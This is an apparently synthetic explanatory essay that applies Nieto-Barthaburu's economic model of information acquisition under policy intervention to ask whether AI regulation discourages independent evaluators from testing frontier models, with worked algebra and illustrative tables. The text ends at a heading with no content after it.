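# Does regulation crowd out independent evaluators' investment in private information about frontier AI models?

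## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Many central banks have an inflation target, such as 2% a year, and raise or lower interest rates to keep inflation near it. A forecaster predicting next year's inflation can buy information that nobody else has, for instance by surveying firms about the wages and prices they plan to set. Whether that research is worth its cost depends partly on the bank. If the bank knows a good deal about inflationary pressure and can offset most of it, inflation will end up close to 2% whether the pressure was strong or weak. A forecaster who predicts 2% without any research will then be nearly right.

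The illustration comes from Nieto-Barthaburu's *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (2026), a theoretical economics paper. Nieto-Barthaburu concedes that the case is extreme, since real policymakers have imperfect information and tools. The effect is milder in less extreme cases, but over a wide range of conditions, a forecaster who expects a policymaker to counteract trouble still gathers less information, or at least no more, than one who expects no action. Nieto-Barthaburu adds that the same reasoning applies to anyone whose payoff depends on an outcome that someone else's policy will alter, such as a bond investor.

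Organisations that test AI models may be in a similar position. A nonprofit, for example, might be deciding whether to spend a large sum to find out if a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Does it still have reason to pay for the test if a regulator already knows the answer, or will fix any danger the test reveals?

The question has some practical weight because governments have begun to rely on such tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named third-party evaluation among the main remedies for how little outsiders know about the most advanced models. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).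 A legal duty to hire an auditor ensures that some testing will happen, but not that the auditor will investigate thoroughly. If regulation weakened the motive to do so, regulators would lose some of the information they rely on.

### The three parties

The developer builds the model and usually decides who may test it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a *frontier* developer, a term that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves for companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The regulator is a public authority with legal power over developers, such as the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act. The third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor the government, and tests models or developers' safety practices. One example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026, a METR team began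 to receive what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean the empirical assessment of a system's safety, capabilities and risks. The methods range from standard question sets to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find how it fails. It counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them, and stay in operation long enough to keep doing so.

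### Information and its price

Public information is what everyone knows before anyone runs a private test. For a new AI model, it would include the developer's published safety report, scores on open benchmarks and the record of earlier models. Private information is what one party has spent its own resources to learn and others do not yet know, such as an evaluator's unpublished test results. That party may later publish it, as METR will do with its risk assessments of Anthropic.

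Neither kind of information is exact. The *state*, written θ, is how dangerous a model would prove to be, on a numerical scale, if no regulator acted. Every estimate of θ has some error. If the errors average zero, their variance is the average of their squares. Precision is one divided by the variance, as defined in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022). An estimate that is typically off by one point has a variance of 1 and a precision of 1. One that is typically off by half a point has a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4.

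The reason for working with precision is that precisions add. Let public information have precision t and a private test precision k, and let their errors be independent. An evaluator who combines the two estimates, giving weight w to the test and 1 − w to the public estimate, is left with an error whose variance is

(1 − w)²/t + w²/k.

The weight that makes this smallest is w = k/(t + k), so each estimate counts in proportion to its precision. Putting that weight back into the expression gives

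t/(t + k)² + k/(t + k)² = 1/(t + k).

If t = 1 and k = 4, the variance before the test is 1. The best combination gives the test a weight of 0.8 and the public estimate a weight of 0.2, which lowers the variance to 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.2, matching 1/(1 + 4). Equal weights would leave a variance of about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from using the test alone.

How much a second test adds also depends on whether its errors are independent of the first test's, which can't be assumed in AI testing. If both tests draw on the same faulty set of questions, they share the fault, and the second adds less information than you would expect from its precision alone.

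The remaining variance is 1/(t + k), so each further unit of precision reduces it by less than the one before. The *marginal benefit* of precision is the rate at which variance falls as the buyer adds precision, and it equals 1/(t + k)². The figures below use t = 1.

| Private precision bought (k) | Remaining variance | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
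| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The buyer weighs the marginal benefit against the *marginal cost*, which is the price of a little more precision, in the form of more staff time, more computing and more experts to judge the answers. For simplicity, the price is a constant c per unit of precision, and removing one unit of variance is worth one unit of money to the buyer. A sensible buyer buys precision until the marginal benefit falls to c, which happens at k = 4 when c = 0.04 and at k = 1 when c = 0.25. If c is 1 or more, even the first small amount of precision costs at least as much as it is worth, so the buyer relies on public information alone. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) has a condition of the same form for agents who must also take account of one another.

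Crowding out occurs when someone else's conduct leads the buyer to purchase less private information. Better public information can cause it. If t rises from 1 to 2 while c stays at 0.04, the buyer stops at k = 3 instead of 4, and total precision stays at 5. Ui, who measures information differently, also finds that public information replaces private information one for one when agents' payoffs don't depend on each other's actions.

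Expected intervention can also cause crowding out by making errors about the state matter less. If a policymaker's action cut the forecaster's loss from such errors to a quarter, every marginal benefit in the table would also fall to a quarter, and at c = 0.04 the forecaster would buy 1.5 units instead of 4. The opposite, crowding in, is also possible. Aoyagi, in *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition*, describes financial markets in which better public information can lead traders to seek out more private information.

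### Three effects that look similar

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Their work refuted the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that this kind of reaction must spoil any economic forecast published with authority.

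Suppose, for example, that 12 serious accidents would occur if nobody took precautions, and that a forecast of f accidents prompts precautions that prevent f/2 of them. A forecast of 12 would then be far too high, because the precautions would leave only 6 accidents. A forecast of 8 would be correct, because the precautions would prevent 4 of the 12.

All of this depends on somebody reading the forecast and responding to it. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) contrast weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, with the inflation forecasts of a central bank's staff, which help to set the interest rate and so alter inflation. Unlike self-defeat, which concerns whether a forecast comes true, crowding out concerns how much the forecaster spends on information before making it, and it can happen even if nobody reads the forecast. In Nieto-Barthaburu's model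 of information buying, the policymaker never uses the forecast, and the forecaster does less research because of what the policymaker will do anyway.

In public finance, "crowding out" usually refers to money. A donor who cares only about the total help reaching the poor will give a dollar less for each dollar the government gives. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* calls this perfect crowding out. Donors rarely behave that way outside the laboratory. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed crowding out and one-third showed crowding in. An extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in donations in experiments and 6 cents more in non-experimental data.

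Those two figures differ too much to apply either one to AI. They also don't measure investment in testing. A public grant to an evaluator might lead a donor to stop giving and still leave the evaluator with more to spend on tests, and a regulator could discourage testing without spending anything.

Developers can also refuse access to a model, or restrict what testers see and how long they have. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In September 2026 OpenAI promised outside evaluators privileges like those of employees, but the pilot it announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such limits can look like crowding out, because the public sees few independent tests in either case. But an evaluator whom a developer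 has turned away may want the information as much as ever. A right of access would help that evaluator, but not one who no longer wanted the information.

### What the answer turns on

Whether the forecaster's result carries over to AI depends on what the evaluator is trying to get right or bring about, whether the regulator uses the finding, and whether incentives or some other constraint limits investment.

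Nieto-Barthaburu's forecaster wants to be right about the *outcome*, meaning what happens after the policymaker has acted. An evaluator may instead want to be right about the state before any regulator acts, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus. Later repairs do not make the errors in such a report smaller, so an evaluator with only this aim lacks the forecaster's reason to invest less in information. Other evaluators may care mainly about preventing harm or having some influence over what a developer does, and they value a test for what changes because of it.

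The value of the nonprofit's virus study also depends on what the regulator already knows. If she knows that an AI model is dangerous and is about to act, she will do the same with or without the study, so an evaluator who wants to prevent harm can reasonably spend the money elsewhere. But if she has the power to act and does not know where the danger lies, the study prompts the repair, and a stronger regulator could make it worth *more*. The question about the nonprofit did not separate these two cases, and everyday talk about regulation tends not to either. A theoretical model in which the policymaker never sees the forecast applies only to the case in which she already knows.

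Regulation may weaken an evaluator's incentive to test without reducing how much it tests. Suppose an evaluator would choose four units of precision, but the developer allows only enough time before release to obtain two. If regulation lowers the evaluator's preferred amount to three, it still obtains two, and testing falls only once the preferred amount drops below two. A shortage of money or skilled staff has the same effect. Kalkar and colleagues describe outside evaluators as short of funds, capacity and information, with very little time to finish their work. Where that is true, regulation would have to weaken the incentive considerably before evaluators ran fewer tests.

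## How expected intervention lowers a forecaster's incentive to gather data

Nieto-Barthaburu models one forecaster and one policymaker, called the regulator here because she corresponds to the regulator in the AI case. The forecaster decides how much private information to buy and then predicts an outcome. The regulator never sees the forecast, but she acts after it is made, and her action changes the outcome.

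The model has a single forecaster and no prices or trading. Its result therefore concerns one person's decision about how much research to do. It does not establish how much information a market of such forecasters would gather or reveal.

### The regulator's rule

The outcome is

y = θ + a + ε,

where θ is the state, a is the regulator's action and ε is chance, which averages zero. Both parties start with the same public information about θ, which has precision t. Nieto-Barthaburu sets the publicly expected value of θ to zero to keep the algebra short, so θ measures a departure from what people expected. In the AI case, a θ of 2 would mean that a model was two points more dangerous than the public evidence suggested, and a θ of −2 that it was two points safer.

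The regulator also has a private signal, equal to θ plus an error, with precision h. She uses it to form her best estimate of the state, written E(θ | regulator's signal), and offsets a share x of that estimate:

a = −x · E(θ | regulator's signal).

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu derive this rule by assuming a regulator who dislikes both missing her target and having to act. Let m be her estimate of the state and let her target be zero. She chooses a to minimize (m + a)² + w·a², where w is the weight she puts on acting relative to missing. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = −m/(1 + w), so she offsets a share x = 1/(1 + w) of her estimate. She offsets all of it if she doesn't mind acting (w = 0), half if w = 1, and a fifth if w = 4.

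The forecaster does not know x, perhaps because a committee is divided or a regulator keeps her plans confidential. He has only a belief about x, with mean μ and variance σ². The intervention he expects is therefore what discourages research. A regulator who turns out to be tougher than anyone foresaw has no effect on research he has already paid for.

### What is left for the forecaster to predict

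The regulator weights her signal by its share of the total precision, as an evaluator would weight a private test:

H = h/(t + h).

The public estimate is zero, so her estimate of the state is H times her signal. If t and h are both 1, H is 1/2, and a signal of 2 gives an estimate of 1.

Let η be the error in her signal. Putting her action into the equation for the outcome gives

y = (1 − xH)θ − xHη + ε.

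On average, then, she removes a share μH of the state, which is the actual danger, and leaves a share 1 − μH. This differs from the strength μ, which is the share of the *expected* danger that she offsets. A regulator with μ = 1 tries to offset all the danger she expects. But if t = h = 1, her estimate rises by only half a point, on average, for each extra point of actual danger, so she leaves the other half point in place.

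The forecaster buys a private signal with precision k at cost C(k). Nieto-Barthaburu suggests thinking of k as the size of a private sample, where a larger sample costs more. Each extra unit of precision costs at least as much as the one before.

His best forecast is his estimate of the state multiplied by 1 − μH. An error of one point in that estimate therefore puts his forecast of the outcome off by only 1 − μH points. His loss is the square of his error, so the loss from misjudging the state shrinks by the factor (1 − μH)². Since the variance of his estimate is 1/(t + k), he chooses k to minimise

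(1 − μH)²/(t + k) + C(k).

The marginal benefit of precision is

(1 − μH)²/(t + k)².

Without a regulator, μ is zero and this expression equals 1/(t + k)², as it does for an ordinary buyer of information. If a regulator removes half of the state, research is worth a quarter as much, because the forecaster's loss is squared.

### Errors that his research cannot reduce

Misjudging the state is only one reason why the forecast will be wrong. His full expected squared error is

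(1 − μH)²/(t + k) + H²σ²/t + H²(μ² + σ²)/h + var(ε).

Only the first term contains k, so the others don't affect how much information he gathers. The last term is pure chance. The term with h in the denominator comes from the regulator's mistakes. When her signal is wrong, she acts on the error and moves the outcome in a way he cannot foresee. Better data about the state would not help him predict these mistakes, because Nieto-Barthaburu assumes that the two parties' errors are independent. If both relied on the same faulty data, he could learn something about her mistake from his signal, and this term would affect his choice.

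The term H²σ²/t drops out because the forecaster's loss from not knowing x, averaged over all the states he might discover, is the same however much data he gathers. The loss is larger when the state is far from zero, since the regulator then has more to offset. From a good signal, he can learn that he is in such a situation, but not how strongly she will respond, because x is independent of θ.

These other terms can be large. If t = h = μ = 1, there is no uncertainty about x, and we ignore chance, a forecaster with four units of private precision has an expected squared error of 0.2 without a regulator. With a regulator, the part due to misjudging the state falls to 0.05, but the regulator's mistakes add 0.25, so the total rises to 0.3. Nieto-Barthaburu writes that a forecaster facing this kind of intervention expects smaller errors at any given precision. This is true of the errors he can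 reduce by research, but not always of the total. A forecaster may therefore be less accurate with a regulator than without one and still have less reason to do research.

The forecaster might reasonably respond by studying the regulator instead. Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong (2020), in *China's Model of Managing the Financial System*, describe a financial market in which heavy intervention can turn investors' attention away from economic fundamentals and entirely towards what the government is doing. Nieto-Barthaburu's forecaster cannot buy information about the regulator. If he could, his total spending on research might fall by less than k does, or not at all, but anyone hoping to learn about the state of the world from his work would be no better off.

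### When the regulator's presence reduces research

Nieto-Barthaburu's Proposition 1 compares the forecaster's choice with and without a regulator. He buys no more information with her than without her if

0 < μ < 2(t + h)/h.

A forecaster who would buy some information without intervention buys strictly less when he expects it, provided that μ lies strictly between 0 and 2/H. In that range, 1 − μH lies between −1 and 1, so the factor (1 − μH)² is below one.

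The lower limit means that the regulator must, on average, counteract the state. If μ is negative, she reinforces it, and research becomes more valuable. The upper limit is 4 when t = h = 1 and approaches 2 as her information becomes perfect. In the 2023 version of the paper, Nieto-Barthaburu points out that a regulator who counteracts the state can violate the condition only by offsetting, on average, more than twice the danger she expects.

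In one of the paper's examples, the forecaster does no research at all when there is a regulator. Let t = h = μ = 1 and let each unit of precision cost 0.5. Without a regulator, the forecaster buys precision until 1/(1 + k)² = 0.5, which gives k = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With a regulator, H is 0.5 and the marginal benefit falls to a quarter. Even the first small amount of precision is worth only 0.25 per unit, half its cost, so he buys none and relies on public information.

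The price of data in this example is high, and the forecaster was not buying much to begin with. If data were cheap, the same regulator would reduce his research but not end it. With t = 1, he stops doing research when the price reaches 1 if she is absent, or 0.25 if she is present. Between those prices, he does research only if she is absent.

### Strength and knowledge

Proposition 1 compares having a regulator with having none, but for policy it is often more useful to know what happens when an existing regulator becomes stronger (higher μ) or better informed (higher h). Nieto-Barthaburu shows that either change leads the forecaster to buy less information, as long as he is still buying some and the regulator takes preventive action without overreacting. This second condition means that μ lies between 0 and (t + h)/h, so that on average she removes some of the state but not more than all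 of it.

Both results come from differentiating the marginal benefit. Its derivative with respect to μ is

−2H(1 − μH)/(t + k)²,

and with respect to h it is

−2μ(1 − μH) · t/(t + h)² · 1/(t + k)².

Both are negative within the range. (The paper's appendix has h where the numerator t should be in the second expression, which does not change the sign.)

The regulator's strength and knowledge affect the forecaster's incentive only through their product, μH. A regulator with sweeping powers but no information of her own (h = 0, so H = 0) does not discourage research, and neither does one who knows everything but never acts. Increasing either strength or knowledge discourages research more when the other is already high.

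To see the sizes involved, suppose again that t = 1 and that each unit of precision costs c = 0.04. Setting the marginal benefit equal to c gives

k = |1 − μH|/√c − t,

or zero if that number is negative. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Mean strength (μ) | Regulator's precision (h) | Share of the state left (1 − μH) | Marginal benefit compared with no regulator | Precision bought (k) |
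|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 81% | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 64% | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4% | 0 |

When a regulator offsets a fifth of the danger she expects, and her private information is about as precise as public information, the forecaster reduces his purchase of private information by only an eighth. If she offsets all of the danger she expects, he still buys 1.5 units. He stops buying only when she offsets all of it and her private information is four times as precise as public information.

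In the middle of the table, a strong regulator with a moderate amount of information displaces more knowledge than she contributes. Precisions add, so we can calculate the total the two parties would have if they pooled their information. Without a regulator, the total is 5, with one unit public and four bought by the forecaster. With μ = 1 and h = 1, the regulator adds one unit but the forecaster buys 2.5 fewer, so the total falls to 3.5. It is 4.25 at h = 3 and returns to 5 only at h = 4, where the regulator has four units and the forecaster buys none. This loss matters only if somebody would have used the forecaster's data for something other than his forecast, which nobody does in the model.

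The size of the effect also depends on how the price of data changes with the amount bought. If the price is constant, buying less doesn't make the remaining units cheaper. Suppose instead that the price of an extra unit starts at zero and rises as 0.01k. The forecaster would still buy four units without a regulator, but only about 2.3 when μ = h = 1, and one when μ = 1 and h = 4. He would keep buying some data because the first units cost so little that almost any benefit justifies them.

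A fixed cost would make the regulator's effect larger. An evaluator may have to spend months building a test before it yields any information, and Nieto-Barthaburu's cost function does not include such a start-up cost. At c = 0.04, the forecaster's net gain from research is 0.64 without a regulator and 0.09 with one for whom μ = h = 1. A fixed cost of 0.1 would exceed only the second gain, so the regulator's presence would cut his research from four units to none, instead of to 1.5 as in the table.

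### Why a trader may react differently

Nieto-Barthaburu extends the results to bond investors. The extension holds for an investor whose loss takes the same form as the forecaster's, but applying it to an investor who can choose how much to bet requires more care.

*Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) studies almost the same policy rule in a stock market. A government helps weak firms at the expense of strong ones, and traders have private signals about how a firm would do without help. When the government's correction is mild and based on its own information, traders use their signals more, and the share price reveals more about the firm.

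A trader cares about risk as well as how much his signal tells him. If intervention halves the effect of the firm's condition on its cash flow, and we ignore the government's own mistakes, his signal predicts half as large a gain, but the variance he faces falls to a quarter. He can therefore trade twice as many shares on the same signal. A forecaster can't scale up in this way, because he makes one prediction and takes the loss on it.

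The traders in Bond and Goldstein's model receive their information free, so the result concerns how much they use it, not how much they would buy. It therefore doesn't contradict Nieto-Barthaburu, but it does show that markets don't necessarily contain less information when intervention makes outcomes less variable.

Crowding out can still occur among many people at once. In *Exogenous Information, Endogenous Information and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Paciello and Wiederholt, 2011), firms decide how closely to follow economic conditions before they set prices. Some shocks make firms want to charge a larger markup over their costs. If the central bank counteracts such a shock, the most profitable price moves less, so firms have less reason to follow the shock. Under the best policy, they ignore these shocks completely. Paciello and Wiederholt regard this as a benefit, because firms that react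 to the shocks push up prices and reduce consumption.

Nieto-Barthaburu studies how a policy action that changes the outcome affects the incentive to acquire information, and claims to know of no earlier study of this question. Paciello and Wiederholt had already described much the same mechanism. Nieto-Barthaburu adds a forecaster facing a regulator who may be poorly informed, and a formula that separates the regulator's strength from her knowledge.

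### Squared error

The forecaster's loss depends on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu use the same loss in their model so that any bias in the forecast does not come from a built-in preference for guessing high or low. Squared loss is also the usual choice in forecasting, partly because it is hard to say how much harm a given error does in practice.

Expected intervention would also crowd out research under loss functions other than squared error. Suppose a regulator halves the state's effect on the outcome and adds no errors of her own. The value of research then falls to a quarter under squared error, and to a half if the loss is the absolute size of the error. Crowding out would also occur if the forecaster weighted high and low errors differently. Someone forecasting danger may well think a missed threat is worse than a false alarm, and so forecast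 on the high side. He would still lose less, and gain less from research, when the outcome varied less.

A forecaster whose reputation depends on being more accurate than rivals has more reason to keep investing in research than the formula implies. If intervention shrinks everyone's errors in the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change, and research improves a forecaster's chance of coming first as much as before. The regulator's mistakes would weaken this incentive somewhat, because they make the ranking depend more on luck.

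The target of the forecast matters more than any of this, because if the loss depended on θ rather than y, the forecaster would buy four units in every row of the table.

### Responses in both directions

The policy rule is symmetrical. The regulator pushes the outcome down if she believes the state is above its expected level, and up by the same proportion if she believes it is below. This is a reasonable first approximation for inflation, since a central bank can raise or cut interest rates.

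Even central banks don't always fit it. In its 2020 strategy statement, the US Federal Reserve promised to deal with "shortfalls" from maximum employment, replacing its earlier term, "deviations". Taken literally, this meant responding to too little employment but not necessarily to too much. Powell (2025) said in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, a speech he gave as Fed chair, that the wording was never a commitment to ignore a tight labour market and that the Fed removed it in 2025. He also recalled that the Fed's interest rate stayed near its lower bound for seven years after late 2008, which left little room for the usual cuts.

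A safety regulator's response is likely to be much more lopsided. If a model proves more dangerous than expected, she may delay its release or demand better safeguards. If it proves safer, she could at most relax some requirements, and she may not bother.

Crowding out is considerably weaker if the regulator acts only when a model is more dangerous than expected. If she knows exactly how dangerous the model is and fully offsets any danger above the expected level, the forecaster knows that the outcome will not exceed that level, but he still has to predict how far below it the outcome will fall. With t = 1 and c = 0.04, he buys about two units of data, compared with four if there were no regulator and none if she responded fully in both directions.

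The regulator's threshold also matters. The calculation sets it at the level of danger the public already expects, so she acts half the time. If everyone expects a model to be far more dangerous than she will tolerate, she will almost certainly act, and small differences in danger above the threshold change only how much she has to do. The symmetrical rule then works well. If everyone expects the model to be comfortably safe, she will almost never act, and the forecaster can ignore her.

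### Strength that depends on the danger

Nieto-Barthaburu assumes that x is independent of θ, mainly to keep the algebra manageable, but concedes that a central bank may well respond more forcefully in a financial crisis. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu make the same assumption and defend it as a neutral starting point, since the dependence could take many forms and they have no particular facts for choosing among them.

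The assumption is doubtful for AI, because regulators are more likely to let small problems pass and act forcefully against large ones. Suppose a regulator knows the state exactly, ignores any danger up to 1 and completely removes anything greater. A state of 0.9 then leads to an outcome of 0.9, while a state of 1.1 leads to an outcome of 0. The forecaster has a strong reason to find out whether a model's danger exceeds 1, but very little reason to measure a danger that is obviously well above 1.

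Under such a regulator, learning about the state also helps the forecaster predict how strongly she will respond. Uncertainty about policy now affects his decision, and a single factor like (1 − μH)² can't summarise the regulator's effect on research. She could discourage research in most cases but encourage it in borderline ones.

### A regulator whose knowledge is fixed

The forecaster takes h, the regulator's precision, as given. Nieto-Barthaburu justifies this on the grounds that the regulator does not use the forecast, so the forecaster's choice of k gives her no reason to buy more or less information. Her precision can be read as the result of an earlier decision about how much to spend on research.

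That fits the Federal Reserve, which has a large staff preparing its own forecasts. But a good staff does not guarantee a high h at any particular moment. Powell said that the Fed, like most other central banks and private analysts, believed until the end of 2021 that the rise in inflation would fade fairly quickly without a sharp tightening of policy. The Fed then had to raise its interest rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, and by August 2025 inflation had been above target for more than four years. A forecaster who assumed in 2021 that the Fed knew enough to keep inflation at 2% would have done too little research and made a poor forecast.

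An AI regulator may have no such staff. If she learns about dangerous capabilities mainly from outside evaluators' reports, h depends on how much those evaluators test, so an evaluator cannot treat h as fixed when deciding how much to test.

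## When the effect weakens or reverses: overreaction, public information and disclosure

In Nieto-Barthaburu's model, the forecaster's gain from research is proportional to (1 − μH)², where H is the weight the regulator gives her own signal and 1 − μH is the average share of the state that remains in the outcome after she acts. A regulator who counteracts danger in moderation brings this share closer to zero, which makes research less valuable. But the share can also rise above 1 or fall below 0, and research becomes more valuable as the share moves further from zero in either direction.

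### Reinforcing action

The share exceeds 1 when μ is negative, that is, when the regulator pushes the outcome in the same direction as the state. For example, a government's own tests might suggest that a new AI model is unusually powerful, and officials might respond by speeding up its deployment and waiving safety reviews. If more powerful models are also more dangerous, this response increases the danger most where it is already high.

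With t = h = 1 and μ = −1, each extra point of danger in the model adds 1.5 points to the outcome, so the forecaster's loss from a given error about the state is 2.25 times what it would be without a regulator. If data costs 0.04 per unit, he buys 6.5 units of precision, compared with 4 without a regulator. He would buy even more if the officials were better informed, such as 7.75 units at h = 3.

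Nieto-Barthaburu's example of a reinforcing policymaker is one who always prefers a higher outcome, but that preference alone doesn't make her reinforce the state. If every extra point of the outcome y is worth the same to her and acting costs her w·a², she chooses a = 1/(2w) whatever she believes about the state. Her action adds a constant to the outcome and doesn't affect the value of research. To reinforce the state, she must gain more from acting when the state is high. A government might gain more if rushing out a powerful model brought it a larger military or economic advantage than rushing out a weak one.

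### Overreaction

The share falls below 0 when μ is greater than (t + h)/h, because the regulator then offsets more than the actual danger. This threshold is always above 1. With t = h = 1 it is 2, so a regulator with μ = 1.5 offsets 1.5 times the danger she expects but only three-quarters of the actual danger.

The regulator reaches the threshold by taking weak evidence at face value. Suppose a noisy test indicates that a model is two points more dangerous than expected. Allowing for the noise, her best estimate should be one point, but she offsets the full two. If she always does this, the outcome depends only on her test errors and chance, so knowing how dangerous the model actually is doesn't help anyone predict it.

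If she goes further, the state matters again, with its sign reversed. Imagine a regulator who bans models outright on the strength of a single alarming test, where a modest safeguard would have been enough. The more dangerous models now tend to cause *less* harm than the others, because she bans them. A forecaster who discovers a serious danger would therefore predict little harm, and he has a reason to look for such dangers. (A ban fits the linear rule only roughly, since it removes all the harm whether the danger is a little too high or far too high.)

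| Mean strength (μ) | Share of the state left (1 − μH) | Precision bought (k) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 6.5 |

These figures again use t = h = 1 and c = 0.04. Between μ = 2 and μ = 4, the forecaster buys more information as the regulator gets stronger, but still less than he would with no regulator. The effect of better information from the regulator also reverses. At μ = 3, he buys nothing if the regulator's precision is 0.5, 1.5 units if it is 1, and 5.25 units if it is 3.

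Nieto-Barthaburu suggests that a policymaker might overreact for political reasons or to establish a reputation. But occasional overreaction would not be enough to encourage research, because μ is an average. If the forecaster thinks the regulator has a one-in-four chance of offsetting five times the danger she expects, and will otherwise do nothing, μ is only 1.25. He buys about 0.9 units, fewer than if she reliably offset exactly the danger she expected.

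### Better public information

A law that made developers publish fuller safety reports would raise t, the precision of public information. This would replace data that the forecaster would have bought, but if the regulator takes preventive action, it would also encourage the forecaster to invest in private information. Since H = h/(t + h), the regulator relies less on her private signal when public information is better. She still responds to the danger that public evidence reveals, but everyone can predict that response. She offsets a smaller share of whatever the public evidence missed, which leaves the forecaster with more to find out.

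To see which effect is larger, take μ = 1. The share of the state left is then t/(t + h), and the marginal benefit of precision is

t²/[(t + h)²(t + k)²].

This rises with t when its square root does. Taking the logarithm of the square root and differentiating gives

1/t − 1/(t + h) − 1/(t + k),

which is positive exactly when hk > t². Better public information therefore makes further research more valuable if the two parties' private information is good relative to what the public knows, and less valuable otherwise.

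The next table gives the forecaster's purchases with h = 1 and c = 0.04.

| Public precision (t) | Regulator's weight on her own signal (H) | k with a regulator (μ = 1) | k without a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

With a regulator, his purchases peak at about 1.53 units, when t is about 1.24. Aoyagi also finds that demand for private information rises and then falls as public information improves, but in a financial market and for a different reason.

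Nieto-Barthaburu is right that replacement is the stronger effect when public information is very good. The claim that it is also stronger when public information is very poor fails at μ = 1, where the forecaster's purchases rise from zero as t rises from zero. More generally, if the price of data is constant, the regulator does not overreact, and the forecaster is buying some data, he buys more as public information improves whenever (t + h)² < μh/√c. With h and c as in the table and public information close to worthless, this holds for any μ between 0.2 and 1, above which the regulator overreacts. At t = 1 it requires a μ above 0.8, so a regulator has to be fairly strong before better public information leads to more private research.

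Better public information also increases the forecaster's total knowledge more when there is a regulator. Without a regulator, t + k stays at 5 in every row of the table, whereas with one it rises from 1.67 to 2.5, 3.33 and then 4, even though the forecaster eventually buys less private information.

If the regulator reinforces the state or overreacts, both effects of better public information reduce research. She relies less on her own signal, which weakens the action that made research valuable. At μ = −1 and h = 1, raising t from 1 to 2 cuts the forecaster's purchase from 6.5 units to about 4.7. Without a regulator, the purchase falls from 4 to 3.

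### When the regulator publishes her own information

So far the regulator has kept her signal to herself. Nieto-Barthaburu also considers what happens if she publishes it before the forecaster makes his prediction. He then knows what she saw and can predict her action, apart from his uncertainty about x, which research on the state can't reduce. He still has to estimate θ, but he now has her signal to help him. The variance of his estimate is 1/(t + h + k), and the marginal benefit of precision becomes

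1/(t + h + k)².

The h in this expression is the free information he receives, which makes research less valuable. The factor (1 − μH)² has disappeared, which makes research more valuable if that factor was below 1. When her signal is secret, the forecaster can count on her to correct part of any danger he overlooks, because she may well have seen it. Once he knows what she saw, he knows she won't correct any danger she didn't see, so an error of one point in his estimate of the state now puts his forecast off by a full point.

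Proposition 3 covers the cases in which both changes discourage research. If μ ≤ 0 or μ ≥ 2(t + h)/h, publication lowers the marginal benefit of research, and the forecaster buys no more of it than before. At μ = −1, with the other quantities at their usual values, he buys 3 units instead of 6.5.

Between those limits the answer depends on the numbers. If the price of data is constant, the forecaster buys 1/√c − t − h when she publishes and |1 − μH|/√c − t when she doesn't, or nothing if the expression is negative. As long as he would buy something after publication, it raises his purchase when

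(t + h)√c < μ < 2(t + h)/h − (t + h)√c.

With t = h = 1 and c = 0.04, the limits on μ are 0.4 and 3.6. The upper limit matters only if the regulator overreacts badly. At μ = 0.2, publication lowers his purchase from 3.5 units to 3. At μ = 0.4, he buys 3 units either way. At μ = 1, publication doubles his purchase from 1.5 units to 3. His expected squared error then falls from 0.35 to 0.2, leaving chance aside and assuming he knows x.

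The lower limit on μ rises with the price of data and the amount of existing information. If her signal had a precision of 3 instead of 1, μ would have to exceed 0.8 for publication to encourage research. At a precision of 4 or more, he has no reason to add to her published signal.

In the formula, the forecaster's research spending depends on the precision of her signal but not on its value. A credible promise to publish her results before he forecasts therefore has the same effect on his spending as showing him the results before he decides how much research to do.

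### Models in which people want to match one another

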